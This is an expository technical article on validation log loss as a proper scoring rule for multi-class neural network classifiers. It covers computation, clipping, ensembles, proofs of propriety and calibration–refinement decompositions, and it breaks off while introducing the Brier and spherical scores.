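# Validation Log Loss as a Proper Scoring Rule for Multi-Class Neural Networks

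## What validation log loss is and how to compute it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each of K possible classes. Log loss is a score for those probabilities. The loss on each labelled example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and the log loss is the average over all examples. Lower scores are better, and a network that gave probability 1 to the correct class every time would score 0. If the network gives probability 0 to the correct class on even one example, the score is infinite.

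Accuracy, the share of examples that a classifier gets right, ignores how confident the classifier was. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy would want to know whether the classifier gave "melanoma" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and whether that probability is reliable. Log loss reflects both confidence and reliability because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

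### The classifier and its data

The last layer of a K-class network produces K raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The top class is the one with the highest probability, and accuracy is the fraction of examples whose top class is correct.

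Labelled examples are split into three sets. Developers fit the network's weights on the training set. They judge, tune or choose a model on the validation set, which is kept out of weight training, and use the test set only for the final score. The same log loss formula can be used on all three sets. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that most classification methods train with log loss. Its own method then fits two constants by minimising log loss on a calibration set, and the paper reports log loss on a test set.

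Validation sets are sometimes used as test sets. The common version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the test labels are not public, so papers can report only validation performance, which they consider a less trustworthy evaluation. An ImageNet "validation" figure is therefore often used as a test score, even though the researchers reporting it may have tuned on the same images.

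### Definition, names and units

For N examples with inputs $x_n$ and correct classes $y_n$,

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Log loss has several names. Machine learning papers mostly call it negative log likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy. The documentation for the *log_loss* function in the Python library scikit-learn also uses "logistic loss". In weather forecasting it is called the Ignorance score, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) credits to a 1952 paper by Good.

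Some authors define the loss as a sum, without dividing by N. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), defines cross-entropy this way, and scikit-learn returns the mean by default but the sum on request. The sum grows with the size of the dataset, so sums from datasets of different sizes can't be used to compare models.

Log loss also has a multi-label version, for problems where one input can belong to several classes at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) computes it by summing K binary losses per example, and calls the result NLL. This sum is not comparable with the K-class log loss defined above, where exactly one class is correct.

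Log loss is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with base 2. Dividing a value in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Language model researchers tend to prefer perplexity, which is the exponential of the log loss in nats. A perplexity of 4 means that the model scored the same as someone who assigns equal probability to four classes, one of them correct.

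### Five cases, two models and two baselines

Suppose there are three classes and five validation cases. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in four cases and 0.001 in the fifth. Model B gives it 0.8 in the same four cases and 0.15 in the fifth. Both models predict the right class in those four cases and the wrong class in the fifth.

| | Model A | Model B | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
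| Probability of the true class, cases 1 to 4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.333 |
| Loss on each of these cases | 0.010 | 0.223 | 1.099 |
| Probability of the true class, case 5 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.333 |
| Loss on case 5 | 6.908 | 1.897 | 1.099 |
| Log loss | 1.390 | 0.558 | 1.099 |
| Perplexity | 4.01 | 1.75 | 3.00 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but A has a higher log loss than a uniform prediction over the classes, so its perplexity exceeds the number of classes. The fifth case accounts for more than 99% of A's total loss.

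A's extreme probabilities can still be the better choice when mistakes are rare enough. If both models kept giving these same probabilities but were wrong less than about 4% of the time, instead of one time in five, A would have a lower log loss than B.

The last column of the table gives the simplest baseline for a log loss. A uniform guess assigns each class a probability of 1/K and scores ln K whatever the labels are, which is 0.693 for two classes, 1.099 for three, and 6.908 for a thousand. A log loss of 0.9 would therefore be poor for a two-class problem but very good for many thousand-class problems.

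When some classes are much more common than others, ln K is too easy to beat. A forecaster who ignores the input can still learn the class frequencies, and the best it can do is to report them every time. Its log loss is then the entropy of those frequencies,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k \ln f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of class k in the evaluation data. With three equally common classes this is ln 3 again. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5% it is only 0.394. Model B's score of 0.558, which looked respectable against 1.099, would on data like that be worse than not looking at the input at all.

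*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends dividing the log loss by this entropy, so that any value above 1 means the system is worse than the naive one. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses the same normalisation and adds that a well-calibrated system never scores above 1. When the class mix in the validation set differs from the one expected in use, it averages the loss within each class, then weights those averages by the expected class frequencies. The baseline must then be the entropy of those expected frequencies.

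### From logits to log-probabilities

Applying softmax and then taking the logarithm, as the formula is written, can fail on a computer because exponentials quickly leave the range of representable numbers. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) report that the exponential overflows for logits above about 11.0 in half precision (16-bit numbers), 88.7 in single precision (32-bit) and 710 in double precision (64-bit).

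Exponentials can also be too small to represent. In single precision, an exponential below about $e^{-103}$ becomes zero. If the true class has a logit 110 below the largest one, its computed probability is 0 and its loss is infinite, although the correct loss is 110.

The remedy is to skip the probability and compute its logarithm directly. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln p_y = z_y - \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

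The second term is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Since a constant shift changes nothing, one can subtract the largest logit, m, before taking any exponential:

$$\ln p_y = z_y - m - \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j - m}$$

*TwinTURBO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, gives the formula in this form. After the shift, every exponent is zero or negative, so nothing overflows, and the largest term is exactly 1, so the sum cannot underflow to zero. For example, if the logits are 12, 10 and 3 and the third class is correct, $e^{12}$ overflows in half precision. After the shift, the exponents are 0, −2 and −9, the sum is 1.1355, its logarithm is 0.127, and the loss is 12 + 0.127 − 3 = 9.127.

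One might worry that the extra subtraction costs accuracy. The error analysis by Blanchard and colleagues finds the shifted and unshifted formulas about equally accurate, so the protection comes almost free. Their algorithm has one further refinement. It leaves the largest term out of the sum and applies the library function log1p, which computes ln(1 + s) accurately for tiny s. Without it, the loss on a very confident correct prediction can round to exactly zero. (For an average over a validation set this hardly ever matters.)

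Most users don't need to write this computation themselves, because standard libraries do it correctly if given the right input. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* takes logits and applies the log-softmax itself. The cross-entropy metrics in Keras' *Probabilistic metrics* take probabilities unless the user sets the from_logits option. Mixing up the two conventions produces no error message. If someone passes softmax outputs to the PyTorch function, it applies softmax a second time, and with three classes even a perfect forecast of (1, 0, 0) then scores 0.551 instead of 0. This mistake is worth checking for when validation loss stalls while accuracy keeps rising.

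### Zeros and clipping

Softmax never outputs zero in exact arithmetic, but a probability can still become zero through underflow, as described above, or through rounding, for example when it is saved to four decimal places. A zero probability for the true class makes the log loss infinite. Many libraries avoid this by clipping, which replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself.

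If model A had given the true class exactly 0 in the fifth case, instead of 0.001, the floor would determine the score. In scikit-learn, *log_loss* clips at machine precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number, which depends on the number format of the input. Before version 1.2, it clipped at $10^{-15}$ by default. Keras clips at $10^{-7}$. The five forecasts would then score as follows.

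| Floor | Loss on the zero | Model A's log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | infinite | infinite |
| scikit-learn, double precision ($2.2 \times 10^{-16}$) | 36.04 | 7.217 |
| scikit-learn before version 1.2 ($10^{-15}$) | 34.54 | 6.916 |
| Keras ($10^{-7}$) | 16.12 | 3.232 |
| scikit-learn, single precision ($1.2 \times 10^{-7}$) | 15.94 | 3.197 |
| scikit-learn, half precision ($9.8 \times 10^{-4}$) | 6.93 | 1.394 |

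The model is the same in every row. Storing the probabilities in half precision instead of double precision cuts the log loss by a factor of five and gives a probability of zero no larger a penalty than the original 0.001. One zero has less effect on a larger validation set, but among 1,000 cases it still adds 0.036 to the log loss at the double-precision floor and 0.016 at the Keras floor, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

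So any clipping should be reported. If the logits are available, the loss should be recomputed from them, which turns zeros caused by underflow into large finite losses. If only the probabilities are available, the report should include the clipping floor and the number of examples whose true class has probability zero. A model that actually assigned zero probability to a true class has an infinite log loss, and the report should disclose this.

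### What to leave out of the number

Training code often minimises something other than plain log loss, and it is easy to carry the extras over to validation by accident.

Label smoothing replaces the target that puts all probability on the correct class with a mixture of that target and a uniform distribution, usually to discourage extreme outputs. With three classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, a forecast of 0.8 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others has a smoothed loss of 0.362, compared with a log loss of 0.223. Smoothing should stay at zero for validation, the default in both PyTorch and Keras, so that the loss is computed against the observed labels.

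Class weights also distort the score. Developers use them in training to make rare classes count for more, and PyTorch then returns a weighted mean. If the fifth case in the example belonged to a rare class with a weight of 4, model B's score would go from 0.558 to 1.060. Reweighting the loss to match the class frequencies expected in use is acceptable, because those weights reflect the conditions the model will face, but developers need to state that they did it. The score should also exclude penalties on the size of the network's weights, because they don't measure the quality of the forecasts.

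Averaging batch means can also distort the log loss when the batches differ in size. Evaluation code typically records the mean loss of each batch. With 1,000 cases and batches of 64, the last batch has only 40 cases, and a plain average of the batch means gives each of them 1.6 times the weight of a case in any other batch. Summing the losses of all the cases and dividing by 1,000 avoids this problem.

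### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble combines several networks, often copies of one design trained from different random starting weights. Its forecast is usually the average of the members' probabilities, so computing its log loss means averaging first and then taking the logarithm. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* does this with ten members, and also with 100 passes through a single network that varies randomly between passes. Applying log-sum-exp to the M members' log-probabilities for the true class and subtracting ln M gives the log of the average probability while keeping the numerical safety of log-probabilities.

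Taking the logarithm first gives a different number, the average of the members' own losses, and that number is never lower. The reason is Jensen's inequality. The curve −ln p bends upwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve, and the function of an average is at most the average of the function. If member m gives the true class the probability $p_m$, then

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(-\ln p_m\right)$$

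This holds for each case, and therefore for the average over all cases. The two sides are equal only if the members agree on the true class's probability in every case. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves the same bound and notes that the size of the gap depends on which class is correct.

Averaging the predicted probabilities of models A and B makes a small ensemble. Its probability for the true class is 0.895 in each of the first four cases and 0.0755 in the fifth, for a log loss of 0.605. This is better than the average of the two models' separate losses, 0.974, but worse than B's loss of 0.558. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average of its members' losses.

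In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) show that the expected log loss never rises as an ensemble grows if its members are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Without this condition, the expected loss can rise, for example when an exact copy of one member is added to a pair of independent ones. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy. In their experiment on telling melanomas from benign lesions in skin images, log loss fell steadily with the number of models, while accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy improved on images that the infinitely large ensemble would classify correctly and deteriorated on the rest.

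Some ensembles average the logits instead and then apply softmax. Log loss is also convex in the logits, so the bound still holds, but the forecast and its score are different. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the two methods on ensembles of two to eight members that mix networks for different types of input. Averaging logits gave higher accuracy at every size. This result covers only accuracy in mixed ensembles, so it does not show which method has the lower log loss. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a fitted number, can be applied before or after averaging. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling the members before averaging can change the ensemble's top class, whereas scaling afterwards cannot. Reports of an ensemble's log loss should include the method of combination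 and the order of the steps.

### How log loss became a standard measure of uncertainty

Much of the modern use of log loss in deep learning also comes from work on ensembles. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) asked whether a handful of ordinary networks could express uncertainty as well as Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and are harder to train. They could not compare forecasts directly with the true probabilities, because nobody knows the true probability that a given photograph shows a terrier. Log loss avoids this problem because the only thing it compares the forecast with is the label.

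The paper described log loss as a popular measure and reported it alongside accuracy and the Brier score, which uses squared differences in place of logarithms. On ImageNet, one network had a log loss of 0.959 and an error rate of 22.2%. Five networks together reached 0.809 and 19.1%, and ten reached 0.789 and 18.7%. Adding the second network reduced the loss by 0.092, while adding the tenth reduced it by only 0.002.

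Reporting log loss is now routine. For example, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for adapting models that handle both text and images, reports log loss for every method, along with accuracy, the Brier score and expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

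## Why log loss rewards both accuracy and honest probabilities

Each validation case is labeled with a class, not a probability, so a single case cannot show whether a forecast of 0.7 was right. Averaging log loss over many cases can, because log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. The algebra that proves this also splits a model's log loss into a part due to misstated probabilities and a part due to failing to tell the classes apart.

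### Proper and strictly proper scores

Take one input, and let $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$ be its true class probabilities, meaning the class frequencies one would find among endlessly many cases with exactly that input. A forecaster reports $p$. If $S(p, k)$ is the loss when class k occurs, the expected loss is

$$S(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \, S(p, k)$$

The score is proper if $S(q, q) \le S(p, q)$ for every p and q, meaning that no report has a lower expected loss than the truth. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to Good's 1952 paper and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. They treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed. Most newer literature treats scores as losses,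 according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

A score can look sensible and still be improper. Suppose forecasters are graded by the average probability they gave to the true class, with higher being better. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the honest report scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while a report of (1, 0, 0) scores 0.70. The score is improper because forecasters do better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about the linear score, its counterpart for continuous quantities. Log loss also uses the probability of the true class, but it takes the logarithm before averaging, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

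### The proof for log loss

When the truth is q, the expected log loss of reporting p is $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$ gives

$$-\sum_{k} q_k \ln p_k = \underbrace{-\sum_{k} q_k \ln q_k}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_{k} q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution, calculated with the same formula as the baseline for a forecaster who knows only the class frequencies. It is the expected loss from reporting q, and the forecaster can't change it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of q.

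It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only at the truth. The logarithm satisfies $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at t = 1. Setting $t = p_k / q_k$ and summing over the classes with $q_k > 0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_{k} q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \ge \sum_{k} q_k \left(1 - \frac{p_k}{q_k}\right) = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k \ge 0$$

The last step holds because the forecast probabilities of those classes add up to at most 1. The KL divergence is zero only if every ratio $p_k / q_k$ equals 1, which leaves no probability for the remaining classes. Then p = q, so log loss is strictly proper.

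The KL divergence isn't symmetric. If a forecaster gives zero probability to a class that can occur, the divergence is infinite. Giving some probability to a class that can't occur increases it by only a finite amount.

The argument covers one input at a time, and averaging it over all inputs X gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \mathbb{E}\left[H(q(X))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(X) \,\|\, p(X))\right]$$

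Validation log loss estimates the left-hand side. Two models scored on the same population share the entropy term, so the difference between their expected losses comes entirely from how far their forecasts are from the truth. Log loss can therefore rank models without anyone knowing q, but it can't, by itself, show how good the better one is. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) stresses this limit of proper scores. A log loss of 0.3, for example, could come from a perfect model of an unpredictable problem or from a poor model of an easy one.

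### Three forecasts of one uncertain outcome

With true probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an honest, an overconfident and a uniform forecast have the following losses.

| Forecast | Loss if class 1 occurs (70%) | Loss if class 2 occurs (20%) | Loss if class 3 occurs (10%) | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.357 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 0.802 |
| Overconfident (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.105 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 0.972 |
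| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The overconfident forecast has a lower log loss than the honest one 70% of the time, but its average loss is higher because its loss in the other 30% of cases is so much larger. A proper scoring rule favors honest probabilities only in expectation, so an overconfident model can easily score better on a handful of validation cases.

The honest forecast here is fairly spread out, but spreading probability lowers the expected loss only where the outcome is uncertain, and only up to the point where the spread matches the uncertainty. If the true probabilities were (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would have an expected loss of 0.433, while (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) would have 0.250, close to the minimum of 0.232. When the input completely determines the class, the entropy is zero and any probability on another class raises the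 expected loss.

Small errors in the reported probabilities add very little to the expected loss. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), moving one percentage point from class 1 to class 2, to report (0.69, 0.21, 0.1), adds 0.0003. Moving ten points adds 0.027, nearly ninety times as much.

### Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper

In the same example, the honest forecast, the overconfident one and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) all give class 1 the highest probability, so each has an expected accuracy of 70%. Accuracy is proper because no forecast can do better than 70%, but it is not strictly proper because countless false forecasts do as well as the true one. Gneiting and Raftery use accuracy, which they call the "zero-one score", as their example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper.

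They also prove a general result that explains the failure. Stated for losses, and leaving aside some technical conditions, a score is strictly proper exactly when the expected loss of the honest forecast is a strictly concave function of q, meaning that it curves downwards with no straight stretches. For log loss, this function is the entropy, which is strictly concave. For accuracy, it is the error rate $1 - \max_k q_k$, which is linear as long as the same class is the most probable. For example, the error rate is 0.3 at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 0.1 at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and exactly 0.2 halfway between them.

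Some well-known sources wrongly call accuracy improper. The statistician Frank Harrell, in *damage caused by classification* (2017), called it "an improper scoring rule". The current version of the post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), describes it as "not a strictly proper scoring rule" in the text but keeps "improper" in the title. An improper score gives forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities, whereas accuracy gives them no reason to report any particular probabilities once the right class has the highest one.

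Harrell shows that accuracy can favor the wrong model, using 400 simulated people whose outcome depends strongly on both age and sex. He fitted logistic regressions with age alone, sex alone, both and neither, and classified people by whether their predicted probability exceeded 0.5. A likelihood-ratio test, which is based on the log loss of the fitted models, showed that both variables mattered, but the model with age alone had the highest accuracy. This can happen with 400 people because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 0.5. In a large enough population, the correct model with both variables would be at least as accurate as any other.

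Lorentzen (2025) raised the same concern in December 2025, when he proposed in *SLEP025* that the scikit-learn library phase out accuracy as the default score for its classifiers. He argued that accuracy had misled many users and noted that it is not strictly proper. He preferred to replace it with a rescaled Brier score, partly because log loss becomes infinite when a classifier is certain and wrong. The project rejected the proposal.

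### Calibration of the whole forecast

Nobody knows q for a real input, but one can ask an easier question: among all the cases that received the same forecast, how often did each class occur? Write $c(p)$ for the vector of those frequencies in the population. A model is calibrated if $c(p) = p$ for every forecast p that it issues, or in full,

$$P(Y = k \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

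*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) uses this definition for "reliability". If a calibrated model forecasts (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) for a large set of cases, 75% of them belong to class 1 and 12.5% to each of the others.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this joint calibration and distinguish it from weaker versions that are easier to check, including top-label calibration, which concerns only the probability of the top class. A model can pass these weaker checks and still make errors that raise its log loss. Suppose a model forecasts (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) for cases where the classes occur 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time. Its top-class probability is correct, so it passes a top-label check, but the wrong split between the other two classes adds 0.056 to its log loss.

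Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who ignores the input and always reports the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker makes this point about weather forecasting, where the long-run frequency of rain is a reliable forecast but rarely an informative one.

### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

The proof above needs only one change to show how calibration enters the log loss. Collect all the cases that share a forecast p. Their labels follow the distribution c, so their expected loss is

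$$-\sum_k c_k \ln p_k = H(c) + \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p)$$

This is the earlier identity with the group's class frequencies c in place of the true probabilities of a single input. Averaging over all the groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

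The calibration error is zero if and only if the model is calibrated. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the forecast is known. It is zero if all cases that receive the same forecast belong to the same class, even when the forecast probabilities are badly wrong.

Refinement error can be compared with the uncertainty that existed before any forecast. Let f be the overall class frequencies, which are the average of c over all cases. The expected divergence of c from f is

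$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, f)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k \ln c_k\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k \ln f_k\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right] + H(f)$$

because $\ln f_k$ is a constant and the average of $c_k$ is $f_k$. Rearranging,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}} = \underbrace{H(f)}_{\text{class uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, f)\right]}_{\text{sharpness}}$$

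Class uncertainty is the log loss of the frequency-only baseline and is the same for every model. Sharpness measures how far the model's groups differ from the population as a whole. A model that sorts cases into groups with very different class mixes has high sharpness and low refinement error. Bröcker derived this decomposition for every strictly proper score with any finite number of classes, and calls the sharpness term "resolution". (Readers of Gneiting and Raftery should note that they use "sharpness" differently, for how concentrated the forecasts are, whether or not the concentration is justified.)

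Log loss falls when a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely, and also when the model separates the classes better. Better separation lowers the refinement error and usually raises accuracy. Refinement error also depends on whether the model can tell hard cases from easy ones, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### The best possible relabelling

Calibration error has a second meaning that is more useful in practice. Suppose someone may replace each of a model's forecasts with another, so that every case with forecast p now gets g(p), but may not look at the inputs again. How low can the log loss go? Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that the answer is the refinement error:

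$$\text{refinement error} = \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln g(p(X))_Y\right]$$

where Y is the true class and the minimum is over all functions g from forecasts to forecasts. The calibration error is therefore the model's log loss minus this minimum, the amount that perfect relabelling would save.

A relabelling g must give all cases with forecast p the same new forecast g(p). If c is the vector of class frequencies among those cases, their expected loss is $H(c) + \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, g(p))$. This reaches its minimum, H(c), when g(p) = c, so the best relabelling replaces each forecast with the class frequencies among the cases that received it.

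Bröcker had already shown much of this, including that the calibrated version of a forecast has the best expected score of any forecast derived from it. The newer theorem gives an explicit method, in which the log loss left after a good recalibration estimates refinement error and the drop in log loss estimates calibration error. On a finite validation set, a search over all functions would memorise the labels, so developers have to choose the recalibration function g from a small family.

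Berta and colleagues also derive from the theorem that relabelling a forecast p with a function g can't lower the refinement error, because any later relabelling of g(p) is also a relabelling of p. If g is one-to-one, the refinement error stays the same. Temperature scaling is one-to-one, so it changes only the calibration error. If g gives the same new forecast to groups with different class mixes, the refinement error rises.

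### A less accurate model with a lower log loss

Suppose three classes are equally common. Model 1 always gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and each of the other two 0.025. Its top class varies from case to case and is correct 80% of the time. Model 2 always gives its top class 0.75 and each of the other two 0.125, and its top class is correct 75% of the time. Both models' errors are split evenly between the other two classes.

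Model 1's log loss is −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.025 = 0.779. The classes in each of its groups occur with frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of those frequencies, 0.639, is the model's refinement error, and the remaining 0.140 is calibration error. Model 2 is calibrated, so its log loss of 0.736 is all refinement error.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, top class first | (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
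| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Class uncertainty | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Sharpness | 0.460 | 0.363 | 0.460 |
| Refinement error | 0.639 | 0.736 | 0.639 |
| Calibration error | 0.140 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.779 | 0.736 | 0.639 |

Model 2 is less accurate than Model 1 but has the lower log loss until someone recalibrates Model 1. Dividing Model 1's logits by about 1.75 turns 0.95 into 0.8 and cuts its log loss to 0.639 without changing the top class. If a hospital will use the probabilities without recalibrating them, Model 2 is the better choice by log loss. If the developers will recalibrate anyway, Model 1 is better despite its higher raw log loss.

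This reversal requires a fair amount of miscalibration. With the same 80% accuracy, Model 1 would still beat Model 2 if it gave its top class any probability between about 0.594 and 0.933. The range extends 21 points below the correct value of 0.8 but only 13 points above it, so overconfidence increases the loss more here than underconfidence of the same size. Bröcker concluded that, in general, a score can rank two miscalibrated forecasts in either order, even when one contains all the information in the other, because poor calibration can outweigh better resolution. Different proper scores may also rank imperfect models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even infinite data would not resolve the difference.

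After recalibration, the more accurate model does not always have the lower log loss. Suppose a Model 3 is also correct 75% of the time but separates easy cases from hard ones. It forecasts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for half the cases and (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) for the other half, and it is calibrated on both halves. Its log loss is 0.568, lower than Model 1's 0.639 after perfect recalibration, even though Model 1's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. Separating easy cases from hard ones reduces log loss more here than the extra correct answers do.

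### Grouping loss

Model 2 and Model 3 could be looking at the same cases. If the top classes are the same, Model 2's forecast of (0.75, 0.125, 0.125) is exactly the average of Model 3's two forecasts. Model 2 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a single forecast to cases that really differ, and this costs it 0.736 − 0.568 = 0.167 in log loss (before rounding the two figures). The name for this cost is grouping loss. It is part of the refinement error:

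$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(c)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(X) \,\|\, c)\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(q(X))\right]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The frequencies c of a group are the average of its members' true probabilities q(X). Because entropy is strictly concave, the entropy of c is higher than the average entropy of the members' true probabilities, unless those probabilities are all the same. The difference is the grouping loss.

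In the extreme case, a forecaster learns nothing from the input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider two equally common kinds of case, one with a 0.9 chance of an event and one with a 0.1 chance. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.693, while the lowest attainable loss is 0.325. The 0.368 difference is all grouping loss.

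Grouping loss can also be present when accuracy is good. Suppose, following an illustration by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, that a perfectly calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 to a group in which half the people have a true probability of 0.6 and half 0.8. The forecast and both true probabilities are above 0.5, so accuracy is as high as it can be. Yet the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points for every person, and this raises the log loss by only 0.024. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 70% risk, that figure is the average for a group, and the patient's own risk may be quite different.

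The same thing happens with a language model's confidence in its answers. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) examines how much information about correctness is lost when a single confidence number replaces everything known about an answer. Even after the best possible recalibration that preserves their order, the confidence numbers can be calibrated and still hide systematic differences between answers with the same number.

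Berta and colleagues show that grouping loss is zero if no two inputs receive the same forecast, and a network with continuous outputs can come close to this. In principle, a sufficiently strange function g could then identify each input from the exact digits of its forecast and return the true probabilities, but no realistic recalibration method could learn such a function. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that putting similar forecasts into bins instead inflates grouping loss, because it merges forecasts that the model had kept apart. After correcting for this, they still found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, especially on data that differed from the training data.

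Each part of the log loss needs a different remedy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, and that reducing grouping loss takes a model that keeps more of the information in the input. The irreducible loss is fixed only for a given set of input variables. If a skin lesion can't be identified from a photograph, no network trained only on photographs will bring the log loss below the irreducible loss, but a network that also uses the patient's age and medical history might.

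## Choosing between log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score

Log loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. Under all of them, expected loss is lowest when a model reports the true probabilities, but they differ in how much loss they assign to other reports. No trained network reports exactly the true probabilities, so the choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher. The main alternatives are the Brier score, which many papers report alongside log loss, and the spherical score, which is much rarer.

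### What the Brier and spherical scores measure

Let y be the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the vector with a one at y:

$$\text{Brier} = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k^2$$

The first term grows with the probability missing from the true class. The second depends on how the forecaster spread that probability over the wrong classes, and it is largest when all of it is on one class. The score runs from 0 to 2, and only a forecaster who is certain of a wrong class scores 2. Some papers, including *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012), divide the sum by the number of classes, and papers on two-class problems often give half of it, so reports should include the formula.

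The spherical score, written as a loss, is

$$\text{spherical} = 1 - \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the forecast and the one-hot vector for y, so the score depends only on the forecast's direction. It ranges from 0 to 1.

If the true probabilities are q, the expected Brier score of a report p is

$$1 - 2\sum_k q_k p_k + \sum_k p_k^2 = \left(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\right) + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

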